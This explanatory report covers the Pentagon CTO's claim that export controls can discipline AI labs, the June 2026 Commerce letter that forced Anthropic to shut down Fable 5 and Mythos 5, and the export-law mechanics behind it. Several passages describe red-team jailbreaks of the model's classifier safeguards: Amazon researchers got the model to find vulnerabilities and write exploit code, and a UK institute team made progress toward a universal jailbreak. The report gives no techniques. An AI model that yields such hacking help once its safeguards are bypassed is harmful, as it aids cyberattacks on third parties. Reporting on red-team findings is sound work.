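# Emil Michael's claim that export controls can keep AI labs in line

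## What did Emil Michael say, and what is his role?

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in October 2026 that export controls are an appropriate way for the US government to deal with AI companies that do not cooperate with it. Export controls forbid sending listed goods, software or know-how to foreign countries or foreign people without a government licence. The United States has long used them to keep weapons technology and advanced chips away from rivals, but Michael's claim is about using them to pressure American companies over how they handle their own AI models.

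His main evidence is a case from June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two models made by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* quotes the order as covering "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic then shut both models down for everyone.

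The two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were frontier models, among the most capable AI models of their time. The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a developer may train a model to refuse to help someone break into a computer network, and may also add filters. Someone who finds wording that gets past both has jailbroken the model.

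### The interview

Michael made the claim in a video interview with Amir Efrati and Leo Schwartz of The Information, a technology news site. He is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI, and he gave the interview on October 16, the day after its first full meeting. The Information published *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* on October 19. Stan (2026) summarised the interview the same day for The Next Web, another technology site, in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*.

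A White House official had earlier floated export controls as a "stick", and the interviewers asked Michael whether they were appropriate for keeping companies in line. He agreed that they were and cited two precedents: past US limits on exporting encryption, and limits on foreign nationals using a technology. He added that the executive branch has many other tools, including Justice Department enforcement.

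He then pointed to what happened in June as proof that the government would act. He said the government found out that an Anthropic model had been jailbroken, Anthropic refused to pull it back, and within two hours the company was under export controls. If a real issue came up, he said, people could "count on this administration, this president to act with urgency".

The two-hour figure is Michael's own, and it covers only the end of the episode. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico report from the day after the controls, describes about a day in which senior officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Both accounts can be right if Michael started counting at the company's last refusal. But on its own, the two-hour figure suggests that the government turned to the law as soon as it saw a danger, when officials spent most of that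 day asking Anthropic by phone.

Michael was sceptical, too, of AI companies that want the government to regulate them. He portrayed them as warning that their own work could become dangerous and asking officials to step in so that no rival gets there first. For example, Yildirim (2026) notes in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently published an essay asking the government to help slow the whole industry. Michael also said that Anthropic's return to the Pentagon, which had broken with the company earlier in the year, was not up for discussion.

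The headlines go further than Michael's remarks as Stan reports them. The Information used "vows" in its headline and wrote in its summary that Michael vowed to use "a range of executive tools including export controls". The Next Web wrote in its headline that export controls "can keep AI labs in line". In Stan's account, the phrase "in line" came from the question, and Michael affirmed that the tool is appropriate, which is neither a promise to use it nor a prediction that it will work. The Information's reporters heard the whole conversation and may well have had stronger words to go on. Still, the safest reading is that Michael endorsed export controls as a legitimate response and offered June as evidence that the government is willing to use them. It is also fair to infer from that example that he thinks they work.

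### Michael's career and office

Michael came to government from the technology business, though he had worked at the Pentagon once before. According to Lazarus (2026), in *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official*, he was born in Egypt, grew up in the United States, went to Harvard and earned a law degree at Stanford. After a short time at Goldman Sachs, he joined the voice-recognition company Tellme Networks in 1999 and helped run it until Microsoft bought it in 2007 for roughly $800 million. From 2009 to 2011 he was a White House fellow under President Obama and worked as a special assistant to Defense Secretary Robert Gates.

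Michael is best known for his years at Uber, which he joined in 2013 as chief business officer. Over the next four years, the ride-hailing company raised nearly $15 billion and reached a valuation of about $70 billion. He left in 2017, after former attorney general Eric Holder investigated Uber's workplace. President Trump picked Michael for his current post in December 2024, and the Senate confirmed him in 2025.

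Michael is under secretary for research and engineering at the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. He sets the department's technology priorities, which he cut to six, and has led the effort to get AI into use across the military. As a buyer of AI, he has wide influence over which models the armed forces use and on what terms, but no authority over what a company sells to the public.

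As a buyer, Michael has been in a dispute with Anthropic since early 2026. He helped lead the negotiations over military use of Claude, in which the Pentagon insisted on being allowed to use it for "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. When the talks failed, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers military systems. Lazarus reports that Michael called Amodei a liar with a "God complex" during the dispute. His account of June may still be accurate, but it is worth checking against others because he is describing how the government dealt with a company he has publicly attacked.

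He does not generally advocate regulating AI, either. At a defence industry conference on September 10, he mocked what he called a "doom loop" of fears about mass unemployment and human extinction. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, reports that he argued the free market, collaboration across the industry and engagement with the government could mitigate the harms. Together with the October interview, this suggests that he wants few standing rules, but strong powers the government can use against a company that refuses its demands. That position is coherent, but it depends heavily on those powers.

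### What the companies have agreed to

The closest thing to a written statement of how AI companies have agreed to cooperate with the government is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which company leaders signed with Trump on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, and an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's company xAI. Microsoft and Amazon sent people to the event but declined to sign, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

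The one-page accord's central promise is "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. It also refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which Basu reads as leaving room for a tougher federal regime. It carried no penalties or timeline when the companies signed it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed too, but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, was happier with it and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

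A company that breaks such a promise has broken no law, which is why the talk of penalties began. The lack of a legal obligation also makes "cooperate" a rather vague word. Anthropic refused in June, more than three months before the accord existed, so it was turning down a request from officials. Judging by his example, Michael's standard seems to be whether a company does what the government asks when the government thinks there is a danger.

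### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on Truth Social on October 4. He named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as chair. The vice chairs are Michael, Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* quotes Trump's post as saying that the four leaders report directly to "the President of the United States (ME!)" and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, also lists the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and Sacks as members.

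The force's stated job is to coordinate the federal government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and the operators of critical infrastructure. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted the day after the announcement that Trump had not said what powers the force would have. Stan wrote that it had no budget, no place in government and no statutory authority, meaning that Congress has passed no law that lets it order a company to do anything or fine it for refusing.

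The task force held its first official meeting on Thursday, October 15, and adopted its charter there. Semafor's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026) reports that this opened a 120-day window for working out how the government should handle the technology. Counted from that day, the window closes on February 12, 2027. Clayton had told the Wall Street Journal that the time would be used to settle how much responsibility the federal government has in AI development, how far existing law reaches, and what Congress ought to do. Michael gave his view of export controls one day into this review, which is supposed to determine, among other things, what existing law allows.

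At the first meeting, the members agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss any new laws or regulations, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

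In the same week, the four leaders sent AI companies a warning that was firmer in tone than the agenda. They said they would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", late notification or inadequate corrective action. The force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

Michael's assignment follows from that warning. He is responsible for the government's relationship with the labs, and he is to build a reporting system that should alert the government early to breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar incidents. This is probably the most practical power he holds on the force, since the official who designs the system has a large say in what counts as an incident and how soon a company must report it. It also gives him an obvious interest in a credible penalty. A lab that promptly reports a jailbreak gives the government the kind of information that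 led to the loss of a lab's product in June, but if it stays quiet, it risks being found out. Which risk it fears more will depend a lot on how predictably the government applies penalties.

### Who holds the tool

Michael cannot impose export controls. That power belongs to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces most of the rules. Commerce imposed the June controls through a private letter to Anthropic, as the former official Chris McGuire explained on ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about technology and China. The pressure to send it came from higher up. Cai and Haslett write that Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other senior officials met that Friday to decide on a response.

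A threat from Michael is therefore a prediction about what other people will do, and they do not always agree with him. In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic" and that the company was "back on the right side". A day later, Michael posted that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk for the Pentagon and its contractors. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, took the exchange as a sign that the administration did not fully agree about the company. A week later, Michael distinguished the military from other departments, saying he was glad that Anthropic had "fixed their issues with the rest of the government" but that the military's needs had not changed. If he had wanted new export controls on Anthropic that month, he would have needed the Commerce Department, whose secretary had just vouched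 for the company.

Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, reported in November that Trump had three times approved action to curb those sales and that Lutnick had stalled. Their account rests on unnamed sources, and chip sales to China involve far more money than a jailbroken model does. But if a commerce secretary can delay acting on a president's decision, he can presumably also delay acting on a request from the vice chair of a task force.

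In June, however, Commerce issued its letter the same day that the president's chief of staff and the Treasury secretary both took an interest. Export controls can therefore be imposed very quickly, provided the White House wants them and Commerce does not resist. Michael can argue for their use and, through the reporting system, supply the facts that prompt it.

### Three questions inside one claim

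Michael's claim raises three separate questions, which may have different answers.

Whether the government can do this depends on whether export regulations cover AI models that people use through a website. Export law developed around things that cross borders, but most people use a model this way while the model itself stays on a server in the United States. The regulations also determine how a letter about foreign nationals can lead to a model being switched off for Americans.

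A department can have the practical means to stop a company without having the authority from Congress to do so. Anthropic's compliance in June does not make the order lawful. Michael also blurs the difference between restricting a model because foreigners could do harm with it and restricting it because its maker was uncooperative.

Anthropic took two models offline, which is a large effect on one company on one evening. Keeping labs in line would mean a more lasting change in what they do, such as safer releases, earlier reports of incidents, or quicker agreement to officials' requests. That change would also have to occur at companies that have seen what happened to Anthropic and had time to prepare.

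## How can export law stop a company from offering an AI model?

Export law makes certain transactions illegal without a licence. It does not give the government the power to turn off a model or to order a company to repair one. But if a company cannot tell which customers it may no longer serve, the only safe way to obey is to serve nobody. Americans lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 for this reason, although the rule was about foreigners.

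### From Congress to a licence

The Commerce Department's power comes from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which Congress passed in 2018. The act covers dual-use items, which have both civilian uses and military, terrorist or police ones. According to Cremean's *AI Export Controls* (2025), the Treasury Department runs financial sanctions and the State Department licenses weapons exports, while Commerce handles commercial products with potential military uses. Unlike earlier export control statutes, ECRA has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*.

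Under the policy Congress set out in the U.S. Code (2021), the official compilation of federal law, the government should restrict exports "only to the extent necessary" to stop items from adding significantly to another country's military potential in ways that harm US security, to further foreign policy, or to meet international obligations. These aims do not include punishing a company for being uncooperative. Cooperation can still matter indirectly, because a model with a known weakness is more dangerous if its maker refuses to fix it.

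BIS turns the statute into detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). To find out whether it needs a licence, a company first identifies the item as a commodity, software or technology. "Technology" here means information necessary for developing, producing or using an item, such as a blueprint. The company then checks whether its plan counts as an export. Finally, it finds the item's classification number on the Commerce Control List, and that number determines exports to which destinations need a licence.

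An item that is not on the list can still need a licence if BIS has restricted the buyer or the use. Lawyers call these restrictions catch-all controls, and the June directive relies partly on one of them. Companies apply to BIS for a licence, and the State, Defense and Energy departments also review the application. BIS can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions.

### Chips, models and model weights

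Export controls on AI usually target physical products. If an American company wants to sell advanced chips to a data centre in Shanghai, the shipment has a named buyer and a delivery address, and customs officers can stop it at the port. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls only work where such physical chokepoints exist, because officials track inventories by serial number. That is a bit too strong, since the EAR have long covered blueprints and source code that people can send by email, though files are certainly harder to track than physical goods.

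A company that runs a model on its own servers can serve customers abroad without sending them the model. The model consists largely of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. When a customer in Paris types a question, the company's computers in the United States work out an answer and send only the text of that answer to France.

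When a company offers an AI model, it is not obvious what it has exported. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes the weights, the dangerous content that a model might write, and access to the running model. He thinks the weights fit export law best, since they are the technology itself, but controlling them would mainly affect the lab's foreign employees, not ordinary users. Dangerous content might also qualify as technology if, for example, it is information that someone needs to develop or use a controlled hacking tool. The June directive covered access to the models, the broadest of these options, and lawyers dispute whether giving someone access is an export at all.

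The government had tried controlling weights before. In January 2025, the last month of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of some advanced models on the Commerce Control List. The entry applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, except open-weight models, which anyone can download. The rule also limited how many AI chips companies could export to many countries, though The Regulatory Review's *The United States Regulates Artificial Intelligence with Export Controls* (2025) notes that it exempted US allies from those limits. The control on weights was meant to stop foreigners from obtaining their own copy of a model, but it would not have stopped a customer abroad from using one through a website.

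The Trump administration abandoned the rule, but accounts differ on how and when. Rozenshtein writes that Trump rescinded it immediately on retaking office, while the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) dates the rescission to May 2025. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports only that Commerce announced in May that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation". On ChinaTalk in June 2026, Chris McGuire still described the model controls as rules that the administration was not enforcing. Most likely, Commerce announced the withdrawal in May 2025 and has not applied the rule since.

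As a result, the administration had no working list entry for frontier models when it decided to restrict two of them. It could have written a new one. The law firm Mayer Brown points out that BIS has a temporary category, 0Y521, for items it wants to control but has not yet permanently classified. A published entry there would have shown every lab which capabilities worried the government, but Commerce instead sent a private letter to one company.

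### Deemed exports

Export rules can apply to someone in a San Francisco office because of what the law calls a deemed export. *Export*, the section of the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) EAR that defines the word, covers sending an item out of the country "in any manner" and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. BIS treats such a release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if a lab shows controlled source code to an engineer who was born in Russia and later became a Canadian citizen, it has exported the code to Canada.

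Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Release*, a company can release technology or source code without handing anything over, by letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals it or by passing the information on in conversation or in writing. BIS excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs.

These rules apply much more clearly to a lab's staff than to its customers, because an engineer may well read source code or handle weights, while a customer sees only the model's answers. Ordinarily, the engineer's nationality also matters a lot, since an item that needs a licence for China may need none for Canada. The June directive instead required a licence for every foreign person.

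### Is-informed letters

The Commerce Department can require a single company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it an "is-informed" letter. The name comes from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which allow the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to "inform" a company of a new licence requirement. The item does not have to be on the control list, and BIS does not have to tell anyone else.

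Agencies usually make rules slowly, by publishing a draft, inviting public comment and then publishing a final version with a starting date. BIS can skip these steps by sending a company a letter, because it has already published the general rule that allows it to notify companies individually. The letter only specifies the company and the item, and it takes effect when the company receives it. Congress also exempted most of BIS's work under ECRA from the general statute that requires agencies to seek public comment.

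The letter does not need other departments' approval, either. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had gone through no interagency review and that none was required. He contrasted this with licences, which the State, Defense and Energy departments do review (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce can therefore impose the requirement alone and quickly, but a company that applies for a licence has to wait for four departments. It would be quicker for Commerce to amend or withdraw the letter.

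BIS had used such letters before, mostly for chips. Just Security says BIS sent them fairly regularly about sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, naming particular buyers who might be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction. The letters often came before a broader public rule. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says Nvidia received letters about sales to China as recently as 2025. The June letter took the same form but applied far more widely, because it named two products and covered almost everyone in the world who is not American.

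Kessler also warned that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict how widely a model spreads if a lab does not follow the voluntary process for sharing new models with the government, which Trump created by executive order on June 2. He said AI companies are now aware of this. Michael said something similar in October, and Kessler runs the office that would impose the restrictions. At the same hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration increasingly makes major policy through private letters instead of transparent rules that apply equally to everyone.

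### The legal grounds of the June directive

Commerce has not published the letter, but reporters obtained copies. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cites two legal grounds. One is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, a part of ECRA about emerging technologies. The other is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which concerns foreign military intelligence.

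Section 4817(b)(1) in the U.S. Code suits this kind of letter well because it lets the commerce secretary impose interim controls on emerging technologies, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". The power is not limited to particular countries. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

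However, Mayer Brown's summary omits that the power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which means through a regular process involving several departments. Those departments must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would slow its spread. The process must also include a public comment period. Commerce can therefore impose an interim control without public comment, but, on a plain reading, only on a technology that has already been through that process.

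Within a week, four House members, two from each party, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about this in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They wanted to know whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process and, if not, what allowed it to bypass the process. They cited subsection (b)(2)(B) for the comment period, which is in (a)(2)(C), but the question is a good one. Kessler's testimony does not fully answer it, because the departments could have identified the technology earlier. Cremean notes that the United States had already flagged AI as a high-risk emerging technology, so Commerce might argue that the identification was done, but flagging a whole field is much less specific than identifying two particular models.

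Section 744.22(b) has no such condition. It applies to "any item subject to the EAR", and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may give notice to a single company. But the official text, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, requires BIS to find an "unacceptable risk" that the item will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, or in work on weapons and other military equipment that supports those services. The section names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and its list of agencies adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria.

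The letter went far beyond those ten countries. Lutnick required a licence for sending the models "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That covers a dentist in Toronto as well as a Russian intelligence officer. The Harvard Law Review essay calls the choice of this section odd.

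Commerce's position has some merit. The section covers "diversion" as well as direct sales, and an intelligence officer can open an account from any country under a false name. A company that does not know who its customers are may be unable to enforce a ban on ten countries' spies. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of what the models could do give the finding of risk some factual basis, but it calls a licence requirement for every foreign person, regardless of country or use, "without precedent".

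Section 4817(b)(1) can support worldwide controls, but only on an identified technology, while section 744.22(b) can reach any item but concerns only the military intelligence of ten countries. A worldwide control on two models that no one had formally identified would need the first section's geographic reach and the second's coverage of any item. BIS reviews licence applications under section 744.22 "with a presumption of denial", so licences are hard to get.

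### Who could still use the model?

Whom the directive covers depends on which wording one uses. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a ban on access by any "foreign national". But the letter, as quoted by Bloomberg, uses the narrower legal term "foreign person", which under ECRA and the EAR excludes US citizens, lawful permanent residents (green card holders) and certain protected people. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* gives refugees and people with asylum as examples of this last group. The term also includes companies that are neither incorporated in the United States nor organised to do business there.

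Suppose a US lab receives such a letter and four people want to use its model: a US citizen living in Paris, a Canadian engineer who works for the lab in San Francisco on a visa, an Indian citizen in Chicago with a green card, and a customer the lab knows only by an email address and a payment card. The table shows which of them the lab would need a licence to serve, assuming that access to a model counts as an export.

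| Person | Ban on "foreign nationals", read literally | Ban on "foreign persons" under the EAR | Ban on exports "to any destination worldwide" |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Paris | May use it | May use it | Barred |
| Canadian engineer in San Francisco | Barred | Barred | Not affected |
| Indian citizen with a green card in Chicago | Barred | May use it | Not affected |
| Customer of unknown nationality | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on where the customer is |

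The rules about foreigners don't apply to the American in Paris, but she still loses access because the letter also covers sending the models abroad. Sending a model to France is an export even if an American receives it. She could probably use the model again as soon as she flew home.

The Canadian engineer loses access under either wording about people. The law is also clearest in her case, because she may work directly with the weights or the source code. Rozenshtein points out that such a control could shut out some of the researchers a lab needs to fix the problem that worries the government.

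The green card holder is a foreign national in everyday English, but export law treats him like a citizen. A lab that relied only on Anthropic's description would turn him away unnecessarily.

The reason for the global shutdown is that the lab doesn't know its customers' nationalities. A card's billing address or an internet address roughly shows where a customer is, though people can disguise their location, and neither reveals citizenship. A French student in Boston looks the same to the lab as an American one. To tell them apart, the lab would have to collect passports or immigration papers from every customer, since it cannot know in advance whom to ask.

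Business customers make this harder still. A company incorporated in Ohio is not a foreign person, but some of its employees may be. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that people can also reach a model indirectly, through an internal tool or an automated agent. The lab may then see only the Ohio company's account, not the person using the model.

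With enough time, a lab could build a system to check all this. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably for this purpose. But no company can check the papers of millions of people in one evening, and until it has, it risks a violation with every customer it continues to serve.

### What a violation costs

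The maximum civil penalty under ECRA is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Penalty Amounts Increased for Import, Export, FTZ, Other Violations* gives the dollar amount, which took effect in January 2025. That amount still applies because the White House budget office cancelled the usual yearly inflation increases for 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026). The government can impose this penalty without proving intent. BIS can also revoke a violator's licences and bar it from exporting controlled items.

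Criminal penalties require a wilful violation. They go up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. An is-informed letter makes wilfulness much easier to prove, because the company can no longer plausibly say it did not know about the requirement. Lutnick addressed his letter to Amodei by name and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". The law also applies to anyone who causes or helps with a violation, which could include employees or a cloud company that resells the model.

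Because the maximum applies to each violation, it grows with the number of transactions. A chip exporter might make a few dozen shipments in a year, but an AI company may answer millions of requests in a day. If each foreign customer counted as one violation, the maximum civil penalties would be:

| Foreign customers served without a licence | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 | $374,474 |
| 1,000 | about $374 million |
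| 1,000,000 | about $374 billion |

Bloomberg put Anthropic's latest valuation at more than $900 billion. Penalties for about 2.4 million violations would reach that amount, and Anthropic described its model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The total would be higher if BIS counted each conversation as a violation instead of each customer. The other formula, twice the value of the transaction, could matter more for a large business contract because it exceeds the fixed amount when the transaction is worth more than $187,237.

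An agency is unlikely to demand such sums, since they are legal maximums, the actual penalty depends on the circumstances, and the government would have to show each violation. But even a small share of foreign customers makes it irrational to keep a service running. Suppose a lab has 1,000 customers who each pay $20 a month, and 950 of them are American, but the lab doesn't know which. By serving all of them, it earns $20,000 a month and risks up to $18.7 million in civil penalties for the 50 who are foreign. Even a lab that is confident a court would strike the order down has to decide that same evening whether to keep the service running and risk the penalties.

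## Why did the government impose export controls on Anthropic in June 2026?

The Commerce Department imposed the controls after Amazon warned officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, and after Anthropic left the model online when officials asked to have it removed. Neither side disputes this, but they disagree about how dangerous the weakness was, how much officials told Anthropic about it, and whether Anthropic refused to fix it. The letter and the shutdown are well documented, but most reporting on the phone calls relies on unnamed people on one side or the other.

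### Unease before the release

Officials had been uneasy about Anthropic for weeks. The company announced its first Mythos model in April and held it back from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so they could fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers found them. *The week that changed AI*, a Fortune reconstruction (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), reports that the programme began with 12 American companies and then added about 40 more.

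Anthropic next sent the government a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. The company later told officials it had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House says it first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this customer, around the beginning of June. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company cut the customer off without needing a threat.

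The Washington Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* advises caution about this report because Jeff Bezos owns the Post and is Amazon's executive chairman, and Amazon's role looks smaller if the controls were coming anyway. People familiar with the decision told the New York Times that NSA officials had no part in it, though the agency could still have pushed for controls beforehand. If the Post is right, officials had export controls in mind before anyone told them about a jailbreak, which would help explain how Commerce produced such an unusual letter in an afternoon.

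### June 9: the release

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to vetted partners. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with several layers of protection to keep the public from using its hacking skills. The most important layer was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests. When they block a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In Anthropic's early figures, at least 95% of sessions ran without a switch to the older model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

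Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published at the end of the month, calls this a safety margin, meaning that someone who gets slightly past the classifiers should reach only things that were never very dangerous. A jailbreak can therefore make the model do something its safeguards should have stopped and still give an attacker nothing useful. Much of the later argument was about whether Amazon had found a jailbreak of this kind.

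The government had seen Fable 5 before the public did. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested the model with the government and received approval to deploy it. Another source told Axios only that officials knew of the planned release and did not object. Any approval must have been informal, because Trump's June 2 executive order asked companies to submit models voluntarily and gave the government no power to approve them. Administration officials accuse Anthropic of failing to "honor" that order. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear that this release would be its first test case.

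One warning was public from the first day. On June 9, Xander Davies, who leads the red team at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models by attacking them, wrote that his team had made "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful tasks. Wheatley (2026) reports in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* that the team got malicious answers to single questions within hours. After two more days of work, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row. Wheatley could not establish whether this influenced the American decision.

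### June 11: Amazon's warning

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company, and it also sells access to Claude through its cloud business. Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 that week, found a way to get information that could help in a cyberattack, and told Anthropic first.

Herrera and Nolan report that the warning reached the White House almost by accident. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, was on a call with officials about something else on Thursday, June 11, when he mentioned what his researchers had found. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He described the Fable jailbreak but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other labs.

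This account rests on two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon, and other accounts differ on the details. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Financial Times story, puts Jassy's talks with officials on Friday, while most other outlets say Thursday. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model, so the warning may have been partly a response to that request. Amazon has said only that governments often ask it about security risks and that it does not discuss the details. Anthropic has confirmed that an Amazon report came to the government's attention and led to the directive.

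Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Fox Business reports that the five had also found a way around the safeguards, but Axios says only that they called, and neither outlet names them. The number of callers probably mattered to officials, though six companies passing on the same finding would be weaker evidence than six separate findings.

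### June 12: the calls, the letter and the shutdown

The government called Anthropic on Friday at about 1 pm Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, puts the call at 1:15 pm, citing people briefed on the discussions. These people say the officials raised a national security concern but did not define it. Anthropic asked for more information about the concern.

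Several more calls followed. Amodei argued that Amazon's bypass was narrow and did not defeat the safeguards as a whole. Bessent told him on one call that he was making a bad decision, according to Politico's reporting as summarised in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). The two sides disagree about whether Amodei was easy to reach. An official told Fox Business that the company had said he was at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denies there was a retreat and says executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

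Anthropic said the same evening that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter had arrived at 5:21 pm. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Lutnick said the worldwide licence requirement was needed because military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. Anthropic says he gave no specific details.

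By about 10 pm, Anthropic had shut off both models for all customers. Fable 5 had been public for a little over three days.

### The first weekend

Customers lost, without notice, the model that Anthropic had recommended for their hardest work. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using it. Partners who had Mythos 5 for defensive security work lost access to it too. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, remained available, so most customers could carry on with a weaker one. The European Commission, which had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, said it was assessing what the directive meant for EU citizens.

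Anthropic had announced a shutdown for all customers, but the US government seems to have been an exception. According to The Irish Times, officials and company executives said that the Pentagon and other agencies were still using the company's most advanced models.

The directive also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from the models. Axios reports that this affected the company immediately, because many of its foreign-born workers need access to do their jobs. No outlet reported how many workers were affected.

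On Saturday, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, published the administration's first detailed account of events on X. Lutnick was due to speak with Anthropic again that evening. By Sunday, senior technical staff from the company had arrived in Washington. The same day, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the controls.

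### How serious was the jailbreak?

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify weaknesses in software, which its safeguards should have prevented. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. Anthropic confirmed both points in its June 30 account. Its statement on the night of the shutdown had mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", not the exploit. The company may not have known all the details that evening, but its first statement made the finding sound less serious than its second did.

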